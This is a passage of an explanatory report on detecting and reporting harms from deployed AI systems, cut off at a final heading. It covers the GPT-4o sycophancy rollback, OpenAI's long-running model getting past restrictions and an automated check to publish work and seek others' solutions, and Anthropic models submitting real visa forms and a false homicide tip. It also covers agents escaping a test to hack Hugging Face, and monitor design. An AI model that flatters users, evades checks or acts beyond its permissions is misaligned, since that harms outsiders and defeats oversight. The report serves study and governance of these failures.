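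The best experimental evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. A filter blocked the 0.09% of the model's messages that contained potentially harmful advice. About 75% of the people who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice, but two to three weeks afterwards they were not measurably better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

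The trial also shows why a developer needs a comparison group. In every group, including the one that talked about hobbies, about 6% to 8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety. A company that only followed up its users would find many who had got worse even though the chatbot had replied well.

But the trial provides little evidence about people in crisis. If the participants had resembled ChatGPT's users, only one or two would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Each participant also had just one short conversation. Programmes designed to improve well-being may do more good than general advice. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with university students, loneliness fell slightly faster among those who received an AI intervention.

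Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, a higher-risk group, for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms. The 38 cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because staff recorded chatbot use only when they happened to learn of it, and nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots. The researchers stress that the records don't prove that chatbots caused the harm.

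OpenAI could test an update directly through a controlled release, giving it to a random half of users first and comparing outcomes in the two groups. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users with signs of suicidal planning needed emergency care within a week, and the update reduced that rate by a fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 350,000 such users in each group. ChatGPT has enough of them, but OpenAI would have to know who received emergency care. It would also have to justify withholding an update that it believed to be safer.

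### The privacy cost of reading conversations

A classifier has to process every message to find the 0.01% with possible signs of psychosis or mania. People tell chatbots things that they may not have told a doctor. If they expect someone to read their messages, they may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot then cannot respond to them. The classifier would also detect fewer signs of distress, even if users were no less distressed.

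Anthropic's Clio reduces this cost by showing analysts patterns instead of individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
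4. Another check removes any description that still contains private information.

When the team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, it assigned them to the right category with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In an audit based on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information, and an outside audit for Anthropic did not identify any users. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed in tests with artificial medical conversations that the layers of protection can fail against a deliberate attack.

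The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts topics, not how well it detects harm. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is also poor at finding rare behaviour. Something that occurs in 0.01% of conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000, and the size limit that protects privacy could remove it. Analysts can partly solve this by selecting relevant conversations first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about politics and then ran Clio on those. A developer could do the same for mental distress, but would again need to define distress.

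When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the size limit and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Counting a behaviour therefore requires less personal information than stopping a particular person from misusing the system. Clio analyses only conversations, so measuring what happens to users would require more personal information. A developer would have to follow consenting users after they log off and link their conversations to surveys or health records.

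## Case reports: unexpected behaviour found in use

Developers can search conversations for harms they already know to look for, such as signs of distress, but they discover other harms only after people encounter them. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found behaviour that their tests had missed, and each company published an account of its response. Case reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is.

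The systems were at different stages of use. An update that made ChatGPT more flattering to users reached the public, while only OpenAI's staff could use its long-running model. Anthropic's models were mostly being tested, but some tests ran on live websites, so real agencies received what the models wrote.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honest or sensible replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

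The likely cause is how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. One signal may reflect whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight to give each signal.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users and more recent training data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal probably favoured agreeable replies, because users sometimes prefer them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

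As a hypothetical example, suppose a candid reply normally scores 0.10 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.04. Each change alone leaves the candid reply 0.06 ahead, but together they put the flattering reply 0.02 ahead. Training favours whichever reply scores higher, so even a small reversal, repeated over many prompts, pushes the model towards flattery. Only a test that measured flattery in the combined model could reveal this.

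OpenAI tested the combined model before release but did not track sycophancy, a risk its staff had discussed for some time. The model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it. This was weak evidence because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up feedback as the new reward signal, and a model trained to earn approval should earn more of it whether or not its advice is good.

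Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday, April 24.** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day. It had expected the effect to be subtle, so it made no announcement that might have prompted users to watch for changes.
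- **Sunday, April 27.** After two days of watching early use and user feedback, staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each conversation.
- **Monday, April 28.** OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because staff wanted to keep the service stable.

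Staff had to know what was wrong with the replies to rewrite the system prompt, but not which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI says the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, though it gives no figures. To roll back the model, staff only needed to know that the previous version was better.

OpenAI's explanation for the sycophancy changed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback. By May 2, the company said several changes may have combined to cause it. The rollback was the right response under either explanation. To find out which is correct, OpenAI could retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure the sycophancy that remains. Neither account describes such an experiment, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

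The company then began adding sycophancy tests to the checks it runs before releasing an update, and promised to block a launch over faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' judgement and to let volunteers try some updates early.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, some OpenAI staff had access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when they used it for other work.

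Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes got past the restriction. The restrictions had therefore protected the company partly because earlier models usually stopped at them, and no test had revealed this.

In one internal test, OpenAI staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions of the benchmark it was working on, which called for a public submission on GitHub, a website for sharing code. After about an hour, it got past a restriction on outside access and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did little damage because it was a useful research result. If the model had published customer data, closing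 the submission or pausing the model would not have made the data private again.

Many safety controls judge one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones, but a harmful outcome can come from steps that each look acceptable. Suppose an office manager asks an agent for a summary of staffing costs. The agent opens the payroll file, copies the figures into a table and posts the table in a channel that all employees can read. It has permission to do each of these things, but it has now published everyone's salary. A monitor can trace the figures back to the payroll file if it checks the whole sequence, but the last step alone shows only an ordinary table.

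An OpenAI model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automated check blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the check in several steps. It stated what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought, so reading them was enough for a monitor to detect the behaviour.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

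- It turned the failures into new tests. Doing better on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use, according to the company, which gives no figures.
- It trained the model further. Staff had found that their models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and training this skill kept the model within its instructions for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.
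- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The finding about memory is the closest OpenAI's account comes to identifying a cause inside the model. It can't explain every failure, because a model that writes about getting around a check has not forgotten the check.

Long sessions also make false alarms harder to avoid. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 1 harmless action in 1,000, a session of 2,000 harmless actions has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. A monitor with access to the context may avoid some of these, but it also has many chances to raise a false alarm because it rechecks the session as new actions are added. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious, and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Too many interruptions could teach users to press "continue" without looking, as with the permission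 requests of Anthropic's coding agent.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. Unlike deployment simulation, this replay used only known failures, so it could not measure how often the model misbehaves. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehaviour than before and that everything they missed was low severity. It also notes that the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour, partly because staff can't recreate the original conditions exactly.

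The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried and failed to enter machines assigned to other employees. These events did little harm, partly because of luck. In aviation or medicine, investigators would treat them as near misses and ask what would have happened if the attempts had succeeded.

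OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is more reassuring if staff used the model heavily, but OpenAI does not give the number of sessions. By the rule of three, 300 sessions without a serious failure would only show that the rate of such failures is probably below 1 in 100, while 30,000 would show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000. Both bounds assume that the monitor would have caught every serious failure.

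### Real forms submitted during Anthropic's tests

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four kinds: running commands on an outside server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required an access token or a fee, and evading the limits of a web tool.

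A model submitted 20 applications for US visas on the State Department's live website. According to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026), it was supposed to fill in a practice version of the form, but went to the live site when the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The applications were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them.

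In another case, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description, and submitted the tip anonymously.

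The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting a form. Whoever wrote them listed the dangers they could think of and missed one, as can happen with any list of forbidden behaviour.

The model sent the false tip on July 18. Anthropic's monitoring did not notice it at the time, and the company discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The police say they first heard of it on October 7; Anthropic says October 8. The police called the delay unacceptable. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found the tip in the website's records, where a spam filter had marked it as spam and it had never been forwarded to investigators.

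Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts in an audit that, according to Cross, began in July. The White House dated the discoveries to late September, in a statement quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). If the discoveries included the visa forms, the May application went unnoticed for about four months, during which the other 19 followed. An alert the first time a model submitted something to a live government site might have prevented those 19.

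Reviewing old transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for more serious events, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests it believed might have had internet access, and found three incidents. But the scan left out some tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

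Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found no other case as serious. The wider search was necessary because the original one had left out relevant transcripts before anyone judged their content. The review covered only incidents of similar or worse severity, so it didn't rule out milder ones such as the police tip.

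Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This fits the visa forms, since the model went to the live site after losing the practice page. It doesn't fit the police tip, because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task in that case. The company says it had found a related mistake in the earlier security incidents, where Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet.

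The fix depends on the explanation. A model that persists has to learn when to stop, while one that mistakes a live page for an exercise needs a clear sign that the page is live, or a ban on submitting anything. Cutting the connection to live websites prevents both failures, and Anthropic has done this for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already made isolation from the internet the default for cybersecurity tests, but the practice form and the random web pages came from other kinds of test.

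Anthropic is also changing its training and moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It built new tools that blocked all the described cases when staff tested them. Blocking them is a minimum requirement, since developers can write rules to fit known cases. A better test would use new cases and also count how many legitimate actions the tools block.

### Emergency and lasting remedies

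| Case | Emergency remedy | What staff had to know | Lasting remedies | What staff had to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New system prompt, then rollback | The replies were sycophantic and the old version was better | Sycophancy tests, power to block a launch over behaviour | What counts as sycophancy and why the old checks missed it |
| Long-running model | Pause in access | The model was getting past restrictions | Tests based on failures, more training, monitoring of whole sequences | How failures develop during a long session |
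| Anthropic's tests | No live internet access in internal evaluations | Which tests could reach real websites | Blocking tools, central infrastructure, changed training | When a model works around a restriction or mistakes a live page for an exercise |

All the emergency remedies could be applied without knowing why the model misbehaved, but somebody had to notice the problem first, and this took most of the time. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault in GPT-4o and one more to complete the rollback. In Philadelphia, nobody discovered the tip for ten weeks, and a faster way to switch off a model would not have shortened that delay.

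Emergency remedies also leave the source of the problem in place. The GPT-4o rollback restored the previous model but did not change the training process that had produced the faulty one. If OpenAI had trained the next update with the same rewards and tests, it could have released the same fault again.

Keeping browsing agents isolated from live websites makes it harder to gather the evidence for a lasting repair, because their developer eventually has to learn how they behave on those sites. Practice sites protect outsiders, but a model may recognise them as tests, and they may lack the broken pages and conflicting instructions that set off the failures.

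To prevent a recurrence, OpenAI had to explain why the model misbehaved and why nobody caught it earlier. The second was much easier to establish, because OpenAI could confirm from its own procedures that it had no sycophancy test before release, whereas the role of the thumbs-up reward is still a hypothesis. A sycophancy test would work even if that hypothesis is wrong, because it measures the model's replies. But a test can only block the release of a bad model, and to build one that passes, OpenAI has to know which parts of the training to change.

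Persistence is especially hard to train away because it also makes agents useful, as Cross points out. An agent should look for another route when a page fails to load, but not when a website asks for a fee or a login. If developers simply reward models for stopping, the agents may stop in both cases. Developers need examples that teach models to distinguish obstacles from boundaries, and failures found in use are a good source of these.

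### Doubts about the developers' accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the main accounts of their own failures, and decided what to disclose and how severe to call the failures. Outsiders can confirm some facts. The police found the tip in their own records, the State Department checked the visa applications, and OpenAI's GitHub submission was public. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its replay of past failures. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. A month before that disclosure, Anthropic had announced an agreement for METR to investigate the earlier security incidents, initially for eight weeks.

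The accounts also omit the total number of uses, so readers can't calculate how often these failures occur. Twenty visa applications would be a rate of 20% if there were 100 practice sessions, but 1 in 100,000 if there were two million. The 19 applications in August might be separate failures or the result of one broken practice page. OpenAI likewise doesn't say what share of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, or how often its long-running model crossed a boundary.

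A planned test can measure how often a behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). This rate applies only to similar conditions. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

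Hindsight makes some warnings look clearer than they were. After OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update, the testers' unease seemed an obvious reason to have delayed the launch. But suppose only one in four updates that make testers uneasy turns out to be harmful. A rule that blocked every such update would stop three harmless ones for each harmful one. To judge whether the rule is worthwhile, OpenAI would have to check how often testers had objected to updates that caused no trouble.

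Explanations of the cause have the same problem. Once OpenAI knew that the update was sycophantic, a reward based on users' approval was a natural explanation. If users had complained that the model was cold or forgetful, staff might have found an equally plausible explanation among the other changes. A stricter test would be to predict, before training, how much a given weight on thumbs-up feedback will increase sycophancy, and then measure the increase.

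## Incident records and surveys of practice

OpenAI and Anthropic each described a few of their own failures in detail. Incident databases hold shorter accounts of many more failures, involving all kinds of AI systems. In surveys, organisations report what they do to find such failures.

### How cases enter the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public and experts submit reports, often news articles, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, reviews them. Reports about the same event share one incident number. In late September 2026, the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed incident 1,697 and report 7,977 as the newest. These identifiers only approximate the totals, but they suggest an average of between four and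 five reports per incident.

The five newest incidents at that time varied widely. An AI tool that transcribes medical appointments had added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. A Florida man had allegedly used AI to make sexual images of a former neighbour. ChatGPT had reportedly helped a man plan a knife attack on children in Zurich. In the other two, American police officers had used a network of licence-plate readers to track women they knew.

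The scribe clearly malfunctioned, but the plate readers worked as designed. Testing their accuracy would not have revealed the harm, but a log of who searched for which plates might have. Dates in the database also need care. The entry for one of the police cases is from September 2026, but it links to a news report from October 2022.

### How MIT's tracker classifies them

The AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model reads the reports on each incident and answers four questions:

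- **Cause.** Was a human or an AI system responsible, was the harm intentional, and did it occur before or after deployment?
- **Type of risk.** Which of 24 categories, such as fraud or unfair discrimination, does the incident belong to?
- **Legal risk level.** How would the EU's AI Act classify the system?
- **Severity.** How bad was each of 13 kinds of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic?

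One incident can cause several kinds of harm, so adding up the categories would count some incidents more than once. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* also counts cases with no reported harm of a given kind as "negligible". If an article about a leaked medical record doesn't mention the patient's distress, the tracker may rate the psychological harm as negligible.

The classifier is itself a grader, and the evidence for its accuracy is limited. The tracker's front page says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. The *Harm Taxonomy* page says that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet been published. Agreement between experts may also be a low standard, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians suggest.

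### Why the records show kinds of harm but not rates

The initiative's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents.

The last trend could have occurred whether or not AI systems became more reliable. Suppose the database gained 100 incidents in one year, 40 of them caused by unreliable systems, and 400 incidents a few years later, 100 of them with that cause. The share would have fallen from 40% to 25%, while the number rose two and a half times. If people used AI ten times as much in the later year, the number per use would have fallen by three-quarters. The share and the number can be calculated from the database, but the number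 per use cannot, because the database does not record how much people use AI.

The number also depends on publicity. An event enters the database only if people notice it, publish it and submit it. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 90%, 50% and 40% for a fake video of a politician, and 50%, 10% and 20% for a wrong entry in a medical record. The database would then receive 18% of the videos and 1% of the wrong entries, so the videos would look 18 times as common even if both were equally common. The online shop's 200 false refund promises a month would probably never appear.

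Harm spread thinly over many people is even harder to record. The *AI Incident Tracker* rates single incidents, so it leaves out gradual effects such as job losses. In an older version of the tracker, no year had more than three incidents in the socioeconomic and environmental category, but these low counts don't show that AI has little effect on work or the environment.

A second database would not solve these problems if it relied on the same news coverage. The OECD runs another one, but each database uses its own criteria, according to a paper cited by Rao and colleagues. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The paper counts near misses as incidents, along with events that caused harm.

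Incident records are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than why. A hospital about to buy an AI scribe can read the Australian case and add invented drug use to its behaviour taxonomy. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a classification that links each system's goals and methods to the technical causes of its failure, but newspaper articles rarely contain the logs needed to establish those causes.

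### What developers must report

Developers have those logs, so governments have begun to require them to submit reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. The California and New York laws cover developers of "frontier" models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

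The four regimes below differ in what they require and how quickly. The last column shows how each applied when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

| Regime | What to report | Deadline | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but may not have had to |
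| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | Law takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Any rogue behaviour by a company's models | Immediately | Demand came after the breach |

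**European Union.** In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) explain why OpenAI's duty to report the breach was unclear. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such models (2025) sets more precise deadlines. Companies that sign it have between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

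The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient. Fischer and Presta write that the Office opened an investigation, but Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission was still planning to open formal investigations.

The AI laws in California and New York focus on catastrophes, which an analysis for the California State Assembly summarises as events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Some smaller events also count. According to the entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's law covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation and increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation and injured nobody. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far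 has clearly met the states' definition.

New York's shorter deadline may also be less strict than it looks. Under the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical incident has occurred. A developer that investigates for a month before deciding could still report on time. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a government health statistics site, and later apologised for waiting until its own investigation was complete.

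In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted real visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delays in reporting. But Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first formal meeting. The task force put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of building a reporting system.

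NIST and two US security agencies then published voluntary guidance with a broader definition than the state laws use. The definition covers any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Hugging Face breach fits this definition. The guidance also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

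None of these deadlines makes a company notice an incident sooner. In the case of the false homicide tip, a 24-hour deadline could have shortened the roughly ten days between Anthropic's discovery and the police learning of it, but not the ten weeks before the discovery.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, argues that the public learned of recent incidents mainly through independent research and voluntary disclosures, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that governments:

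1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to the agent responsible
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly
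7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

One reason to record near misses is that they are more common than harmful incidents, so they provide more evidence about which safeguards fail. Suppose AI agents try to get past a company's controls 100 times a year, and two of the attempts cause harm. If one safeguard failed in 30 of the 100 attempts, a record of all of them would make its weakness obvious, but a record of only the two harmful attempts might not include that safeguard at all.

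Developers write the accounts of their own failures, a problem that independent investigation addresses. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI says that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents had a limited scope and left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules don't require independent investigations. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who reviews a company's general practices would not necessarily reconstruct a particular failure, so these audits may not meet GovAI's third recommendation.

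The fourth and fifth recommendations matter because investigators can't recover evidence that nobody kept. If a company deletes its agents' transcripts after 30 days but doesn't discover an incident until day 72, it may know what happened on the victim's website but not what its agent was trying to do.

### Open models and agents

GovAI's proposals mostly concern large developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argues that this focus leaves out much of the risk and proposes changes to New York's law.

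Matias and Zhang's first objection is to the computing threshold. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. The danger of such a system depends on what it can reach and do, as well as on the computing used to train its model. Matias and Zhang would therefore base the rules on a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

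Their second objection is that developers can't always see incidents. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search the transcripts. But if a company downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees nothing. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the businesses that deploy the model.

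That would bring in far more organisations, many of them small. The online shop could report that its chatbot made false promises, but it might not know whether the model, the policy pages or its own instructions caused them. Several companies might also report the same event. Matias and Zhang call for common standards for incident reports and later analyses. Without such standards, the reports would be hard to combine.

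### Objections to mandatory reporting

A broad definition of a near miss could produce more reports than anyone can investigate. At the rate a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's replays of coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a million tasks a month would produce about 627 flags. If a tenth of these counted as near misses, the company would have to file about 63 reports a month, and a low threshold could make the important ones hard to find. Participants in NIST's workshops also complained that administrative work already discourages monitoring.

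Regulators can reduce the reporting burden by treating severe and minor events differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A government could require a prompt report of each serious incident but accept a monthly summary of near misses. Matias and Zhang suggest building infrastructure that makes each report easier to file.

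Publishing incident reports can be risky because an agent's logs may contain customers' personal data, and a description of an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to bill text published by Sidley. The state will instead publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

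Secrecy makes it harder for others to learn from a report. If one developer finds that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, its competitors need to know within days, so an annual summary would come too late. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says that details of how the agreement is implemented and used are unclear.

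**Self-incrimination.** A useful report covers what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use the same information against the company. A company may therefore write less or avoid looking for incidents. Matias and Zhang write that New York's law already gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting.

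A safe harbour could reduce this fear. In mid-November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the software company Emergent's news page. This advice would not stop state officials or injured people from suing. Broader protection might encourage more candour, but it could also shield careless companies. One compromise would be to prevent courts from using the reports as evidence while letting victims sue using other evidence.

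### What practitioners told NIST

Incident reports start with failures that somebody noticed. To learn why monitoring often falls short, NIST asked people who do it, in three online workshops in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues report that the workshops included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two were small and by invitation only. The third had 157 participants, including people who build, deploy, evaluate and study AI systems.

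The team also reviewed 87 papers. It started with a few NIST experts had chosen, then added others by following citations and taking suggestions from participants. To qualify, a paper had to describe a real case of monitoring or improve monitoring methods.

Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by subject, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. They used NIST's six categories of monitoring and three labels for problems. A gap is an area that needs more attention, a barrier is a known obstacle, and an open question is one nobody has settled. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are not quite word for word.

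The main problems fall into four groups:

- **Methods.** Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring and didn't know which commercial tools anyone had assessed. Measures that suit one use often don't suit another. One participant said that people in the field ignore the uncertainty in their measurements.
- **Visibility.** Organisations often can't see how outside applications use their data, or which AI services employees use on personal accounts. A model's developer may not know how customers use it unless they say so. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.
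- **Drift.** Participants asked how to tell when a model has become outdated, and whether anyone had measured its original performance for comparison. Outcome labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.
- **Incentives.** Customers may not pay for monitoring, and companies gain little by publicising their incidents. Monitoring also needs computing power and trained staff. One participant warned that organisations without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

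The problems with drift closely match the theory of distribution shift, while the other problems are mostly organisational. A company with an excellent grader could still miss a harm because the relevant transcripts belong to a customer.

The NIST findings show which problems practitioners recognise, but not how common those problems are. If 20 participants mention a lack of standards and five mention drift, the lack of standards may be the bigger problem, or drift may be harder to notice. The results also depended on the source. Human factors, such as how users respond to a system, made up a larger share of workshop statements than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Invited experts probably know more about monitoring than the average company does. The work dates from the first half of 2025, before the agent breakouts that led to the recent reporting demands.

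### How many US hospitals check their models

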